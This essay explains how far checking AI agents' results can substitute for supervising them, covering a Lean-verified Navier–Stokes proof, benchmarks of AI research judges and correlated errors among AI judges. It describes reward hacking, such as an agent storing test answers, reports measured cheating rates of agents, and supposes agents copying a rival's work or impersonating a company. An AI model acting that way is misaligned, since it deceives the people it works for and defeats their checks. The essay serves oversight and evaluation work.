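Sometimes people can check a result so thoroughly that it hardly matters who produced it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 in a minute. The check works equally well whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a guess or 10,000 untrusted agents. A buyer who can check results this easily has much less need to test, approve or supervise the agents that produced them. But few jobs have results that can be checked this well, and checking a result reveals little about what the agents did to get it.

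### What the Lean proof establishes

The Navier–Stokes proof is the clearest large example. OpenAI's agents searched for 88 hours and produced a 166-page argument. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a proof checker, and verify it. In Lean, every definition and step is code. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so a single gap would have kept the whole proof from passing.

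This removes most of the worry about the agents' reliability. If GPT-6 Astra had invented a step, or if all 10,000 agents had shared a misconception, Lean would have rejected the result. OpenAI would have lost time and money, but nobody would have believed a false theorem. Correlated failures make it hard for agents to check each other, but they don't affect a fixed program that checks the work in a completely different way.

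People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, as Quanta Magazine points out. OpenAI's statement had to match version C of the official problem, in which a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts out smooth. By 2023, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown that a version of the Euler equations breaks down under a messy force, and making the force smooth was the main obstacle left. If the Lean code had defined smoothness too loosely, Lean could have accepted a correct proof of an easier theorem.

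Whoever checks the statement must therefore read every definition it uses. They must also read the assumptions behind the proof, because an author can add one as strong as the conclusion. This is still far less work than checking 166 pages line by line.

Formal proofs used to be too expensive for most purposes. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* cites a 2005 estimate that it took 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take people 132,800 hours, compared with 17 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many copies of the model may have run at once. A reader of the post estimated that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million, about a tenth of what the mathematicians' time would have cost. Even a tenfold saving would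 make formal proof practical for many more jobs.

### A correct proof that taught mathematicians little

Two weeks after the announcement, few mathematicians doubted the AI's proof, but many complained that they learned almost nothing from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said, "The paper is not written for humans". It does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas connect. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

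Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a broader complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argue that famous problems were useful because solving one was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the new ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. When AI solves a problem directly, the solution no longer shows that anyone understands more than before. The medallists also object that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or cite the earlier work they build on.

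Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. The human-written classification of finite simple groups, for example, is spread over thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs collectively too. This is plausible for a few famous results, but AI can now produce hundreds of proofs in a month, and somebody has to choose which ones to spend years interpreting.

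Understanding also has practical value. The Navier–Stokes result has no immediate use, because real fluids are made of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. But Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could improve models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Most of the practical benefit would therefore come from understanding why the equations break down, which Lean does not provide.

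The delivery company could face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose agents produce a charging timetable for 1,000 robots, and a short program confirms that no charger has two robots at once. The timetable is correct, but if a charger fails at noon and nobody knows why it works, staff cannot tell which parts of the timetable they can safely change, so they have to ask the agents for a new one.

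Good checkers may also affect which problems people work on. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that researchers may come to favour questions that suit automated mathematics over those that experts consider significant. Any employer who pays only for results that a program can check runs a similar risk.

### What the proof leaves out about the agents' conduct

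A correct result does not show that the agents behaved properly while producing it. If an agent breaks into a rival's computer and copies a correct proof, the proof checker Lean will still accept it.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof is partly about this. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had used several AI models, including OpenAI's, to work on closely related problems. Buckmaster told NPR that circumstantial evidence suggested OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it had admitted. He added that the "they" who knew more might be the agents.

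OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its public release. It also says the proofs differ significantly and that the two groups solved different versions of the Euler problem. The company doesn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers it unlikely. Axios says the wider issue is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

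Lean cannot settle any of this. The differences between the proofs are some evidence against direct copying, but they do not rule out a hint about which approach to try. To find out, an investigator would need records of what the agents read, what data the model was trained on and who had access to that data. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout. These measures limit the harm agents can do while they work, whether or not their final answer is right.

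People can therefore trust a result that passes a correctness check without trusting the agents' reasoning, but they still need to supervise the agents. Suppose the delivery company's agents are looking for cheaper batteries. The purchasing manager can easily confirm the price they find, but would still want to know if they got it by pretending to be another company.

### How well can people check other kinds of work?

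The table below arranges different kinds of work roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Kind of work | How people can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker examines every step | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Software with tests | Run the program on chosen inputs | Faults on other inputs, or code written only to pass the tests |
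| Engineering design | Calculate, simulate and build prototypes | Wear, weather and misuse over several years |
| Research judgement | Compare the opinions of experts | An idea that experts wrongly like or dislike |
| Physical action that nobody can undo | Inspect the outcome afterwards | Nothing, perhaps, but it is too late to prevent harm |

How well a program can be checked depends on how well somebody has specified what it should do. If the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Engineers could prove that program correct in Lean, and it would still be useless. They also need to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

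Tests are also less reliable when agents can work out what is in them. An agent asked to speed up the delivery company's route planner could store the answers to the 200 test routes and pass every test without improving the planner. This is called reward hacking, and models can learn it in training when developers reward them for passing a check. The company can reduce the problem by keeping some test routes secret.

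TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security firm Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat in this way across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Several other companies' models had rates of 10% or more. If 1,000 agents each had ten such opportunities a day, at a rate of 0.8% they would cheat about 80 times a day. Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities than Gray Swan's scenarios, but even the lowest rate is too high to leave a large group unchecked.

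Using more agents is also riskier when the check is imperfect. Suppose a task is too hard for any of the agents, and the tests wrongly pass 1% of bad programs. One agent has a 1% chance of getting a bad program accepted, but if 10,000 agents each submit one, about 100 will pass. If ten of the 10,000 programs were good, about 110 would pass, most of them bad. An exact checker would pass only the ten good ones.

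Engineering designs take longer to check. If an agent designs a new wheel bracket, an engineer can calculate its strength, simulate it and break a few prototypes within a week. But these tests won't show directly whether the bracket can withstand five winters of salt. A machine can imitate five winters in a month, but its results are reliable only if the wear it produces resembles real wear. The company could fit the bracket to 20 robots first to limit the damage if the design is bad.

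If an action can't be undone, people have to check the plan instead of the result. For example, a drone can photograph the ground before it drops a parcel, and a separate program can block the release if anyone is below. The camera or the program may miss someone, though, or someone may walk under the drone after the photograph. The company therefore still needs testing, live monitoring and approval, which would matter less if a good check of the result were enough.

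### Can AI models judge research?

AI agents already do well at research when they can measure success. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents that developed methods for reducing ten known faults in how models behave. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people can give such tasks even to AI they do not trust, because anyone can verify the score. But people still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and some questions, such as whether a safety method will keep working on more capable models, are hard to reduce to a score.

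In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make judgements that can't be checked exactly, by asking them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A model that did this well could help decide which ideas from thousands of agents deserve time and computing power.

They first had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers worked alone at first, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

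The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had reported strong confidence and scored the proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with other researchers' scores and estimated that experts would agree with the preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

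Part of the gap comes from identifiable mistakes. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions included a rubric telling people not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Better prompts might close some of the gap.

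Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. The margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so they may be no worse than Fable 5. But being good at general tasks evidently does not guarantee that a model will choose between research proposals as experienced people do.

The human scores should also be read with caution, because researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs before any discussion and without selecting for confidence, hardly more often than by chance. The 77% applies only to clear cases left after two rounds of filtering. A reader who commented on *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used little text and could not search the web. People and Fable 5 might both do better with more time and information.

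TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring outcomes by comparing AI proposals based on research up to 2025 with papers that people published in 2026. It covered more than 90,000 proposals from six models. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals below the published papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because published papers are a selected group, but it suggests that a judge impressed by good presentation would often choose the wrong proposals.

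### When do more judges help?

If one AI judge is unreliable, a company might ask several and go with the majority. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that this works when each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If three such judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

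Now suppose all the judges share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same 10% of questions. On the other 90%, they make independent errors and are right about 89% of the time, so each judge is still 80% accurate overall. The table compares this case with fully independent judges and with identical ones.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | One shared misconception | Identical judges |
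|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 90% | 80% |

With a shared misconception, the majority can never be right more than 90% of the time, however many judges the company adds.

On TASTE, 13 independent judges that were each right 60% of the time would match the experts' 77% by majority vote. Asking Fable 5 the same question 13 times would not achieve this, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. If nine independent judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority vote is right only 38% of the time.

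Real AI judges are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each question already had answers from 100 people, and the most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula given earlier for forecasters, that makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72% of questions, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

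Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable answers. The models are also older than the best current ones. But newer and more accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on a standard set of paired answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges who are each wrong on 8% of questions would both be wrong on about 0.6%. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%.

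Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's Gemini models. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (which anyone can download), with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed group scored 91.5%, slightly below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group scored higher, 71.3% to 68%.

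Shared errors matter particularly when AI judges assess other AI models, as they often do in training. One model chooses the better of two answers, and developers use its choices to train another. If both models have the same misconception, the judge may approve the mistake and the training may strengthen it. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a judge no more capable than the model it assesses can at most halve the number of answers that people must label, even after the best possible correction for bias. For the most capable models, there may be no stronger judge.

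Counting votes as if they were independent can also make weak evidence look strong. If ten judges compare two systems on 100 questions, they produce 1,000 votes but cover only 100 questions. In one set of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time when they treated every vote as separate evidence, but only 52% of the time when they treated each question as one piece of evidence.

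Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers, to measure their accuracy and find which mistakes they share. More sophisticated ways of combining votes may add little to simple majority voting. When the team gave a program 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight new datasets and let it select a voting method, it selected a simple majority every time. Kohli similarly found that established alternatives to majority voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

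A company might instead let AI judges settle the cases on which they all agree and send people only the disagreements. This would save a lot of work, but nobody would see the mistakes that all the judges share. In Kohli's main test, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The company should also have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. At the same error rate, a sample of 100 would contain about nine mistakes.
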